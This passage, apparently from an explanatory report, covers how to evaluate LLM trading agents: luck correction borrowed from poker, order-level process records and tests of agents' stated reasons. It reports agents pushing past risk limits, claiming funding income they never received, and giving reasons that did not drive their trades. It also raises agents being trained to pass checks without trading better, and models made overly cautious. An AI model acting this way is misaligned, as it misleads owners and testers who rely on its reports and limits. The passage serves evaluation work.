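Neither score measures profit in dollars. When Zhang followed the rule that supplied the policy's buy signals and never sold, the portfolio alpha was 51% a year, the same as the policy's. But the rule lost $2.37 million while the policy made $4.99 million, partly because the rule kept buying stocks that then fell.

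### Luck correction in poker

Poker researchers face a similar problem with noise. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the program Claudico lost an 80,000-hand match against four professionals by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Their method, AIVAT, subtracts an estimate of the luck in each hand. In its simplest form, for one chance event,

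corrected result = actual result − [u(o) − ū],

where u(o) is the estimated worth of the event that occurred, such as being dealt strong cards, and ū is the average worth of all the events that could have occurred, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose good and bad cards are equally likely, and the tester estimates that they are worth +100 and −100 chips. The average worth is then zero.

| Hand | Cards | Actual result | Estimated luck | Corrected result |
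|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | +110 | +100 | +10 |
| 2 | Good | +80 | +100 | −20 |
| 3 | Good | +110 | +100 | +10 |
| 4 | Bad | −80 | −100 | +20 |
| Average | | +55 | +50 | +5 |
| Standard error | | 46 | | 9 |

The player won 55 chips a hand, but 50 of them came from getting good cards three times out of four. The correction reduces the standard error as much as playing about 28 times as many hands would. It introduces no bias, even if 100 is a poor estimate, because good and bad cards are equally likely and the amounts subtracted therefore average zero over many deals. A poor estimate only removes less of the noise.

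The full method, AIVAT, also corrects for random choices by any player whose strategy the tester knows. Burch and colleagues found that it cut the number of hands needed more than tenfold. *PokerSkill* (2026) applied it to language models playing poker and found that 5,000 corrected hands gave about the same precision as 150,000 uncorrected ones. The correction can also reverse a result, as it did when the poker program Pluribus lost chips overall in a test against professionals but AIVAT showed that it had outplayed them.

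The tester must know the probabilities to calculate ū. They are known for a deck of cards but not for tomorrow's share prices. Suppose a tester corrects an index fund's return for market luck, assuming that the market returns 10% a year on average when the true average is 5%. The corrected return will be five percentage points a year too high, however long the test lasts.

Regression avoids this by subtracting the market's whole contribution, not just the part due to luck, but the resulting alpha leaves out the reward for holding the market. Regression also removes less noise. If exposures explained two-thirds of the variance in the worked case, a third of it would remain, compared with about a thirtieth in *PokerSkill*. In a simulated market, the tester sets the probabilities, so AIVAT could work there.

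Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show that testers must fix their estimates of luck before they see the results. When they tuned the estimates to the hands from the Pluribus test, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds a hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet). They cannot all have won, because one player's gain is another's loss, and poker players consider even a tenth of a big blind a hand an immense margin. Other estimates could make the same player look like a significant winner or loser. A tester who chooses a benchmark portfolio or a list of style factors after seeing an agent's returns has some of the same freedom to change the result.

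### Process records

Testers can measure an agent's behaviour much sooner than its profit, because later prices add no noise to it. For example, the size of an order is known as soon as the agent places it. An agent that breaks a rule on one order in five has an 89% chance of breaking it at least once in ten orders. The skilled agent in the worked case needs nearly four years for an even chance of a statistically significant profit.

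For example, the prompts in DXRG's fleet listed the three assets with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three with the highest trading volume. The agents opened 46.5% of their positions in listed assets, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had chosen at random. They also picked the third-largest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth-largest, which just missed the list. Barton and colleagues note that a preference like this can show up within a day, while profits take weeks to interpret.

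**Position size.** The fleet's agents did not adjust their leverage to volatility, and they took larger positions in more volatile assets. The median position was $3,500 in the calmest sixth of the data and $5,000 in the most volatile sixth, while the median return fell from −0.11% to −0.98%. An owner could have seen this pattern in the orders before most of the losses occurred.

A tester can also measure how far an agent's requests exceed its limits. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, records both the portfolio an agent asks for and the portfolio a separate risk check allows. If an agent wants 60% in one stock and 40% in another, and the limit is 35% each, the check removes 25 + 5 = 30 percentage points. The account would show only 35% in each stock, so a tester who looked only at holdings would miss the agent's repeated attempts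 to exceed its limits.

To check an agent's loss limits, the tester should compare its exit plan with the orders that reached the exchange. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions in DXRG's fleet without the automatic exits meant to limit their losses. The agents' plans would have looked sound, and their returns would have too if prices had risen.

An agent's stated reasons can be false. Some of DXRG's agents reported income from funding payments (regular transfers between the holders of perpetual futures) although their simulated accounts received none. Ren and colleagues describe research on financial classification in which the inputs that models named as important did not match the ones that drove their answers.

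A tester can check an agent's stated reason for a decision by changing the information it refers to and running the agent again. In Wang's study, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. They sold 31.4% of the stocks they held that had recent bad news, and 31.2% when Wang hid the headlines, so they were probably reacting to prices. The headlines seemed to affect purchases, since the agents favoured stocks with good news. But two models that traded without headlines, or with another company's headlines, earned about as much as before.

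Zhu and colleagues ran a similar check on company names. When given a Chinese stock's code, the model Step-3.5-Flash recommended buying more of the stock as a "defensive blue-chip". When they hid the codes and supplied the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. The stated reason came from what the model had learned about the company in training, not from the data supplied.

### Whether process checks only reward agreement

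Process scores can reward an agent for trading the way its evaluator would. A reviewer who believes in buying cheap stocks would give a low score to a rule that buys recent winners, but such a rule earned more than any of Wang's six models in 2020 and 2026. An agent with unusually good forecasts for volatile coins might be right to take larger positions in them. Developers could also train an agent to pass the checks without improving its decisions.

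Some evidence supports this objection. In Xue's simulated markets, a rule-based agent returned 45.9% when it could hold up to half its account in one asset and 24.3% when the limit was 20%, while its maximum drawdown fell only from 2.6% to 1.8%. An evaluator who preferred the stricter limit would have favored giving up nearly half the return for a slightly smaller drawdown. Xue also found that false reports of past violations could make language models excessively cautious, and a simple check for caution would reward this behavior. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which models that followed every rule still had large drawdowns under stress.

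Some checks don't depend on a theory of good trading. If an owner sets a loss limit, obeying it is part of the task. A tester can also check whether a headline existed when the agent cited it. A general rule, such as using less leverage in volatile assets, needs evidence that it improves results, but that evidence can come from other agents. DXRG's 6,400 closed positions came from hundreds of agents. Even without the forced liquidations, the median return worsened from −0.09% in the calmest group to −0.54% in the most volatile. A tester can use a large pool like this to learn which habits tend to lose money, then look for them in the first few days of a new agent's orders.

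This would also meet the investor's demand that scores for decisions predict profits. But the pooled positions must come from conditions similar to the new agent's. DXRG's positions came from one exchange over 47 days, mostly in simulated accounts, and agents with different settings had different reasons for choosing the more volatile assets. Before relying on a rule derived from these positions, a tester should change the leverage of otherwise identical agents and check whether the results improve in a later period.
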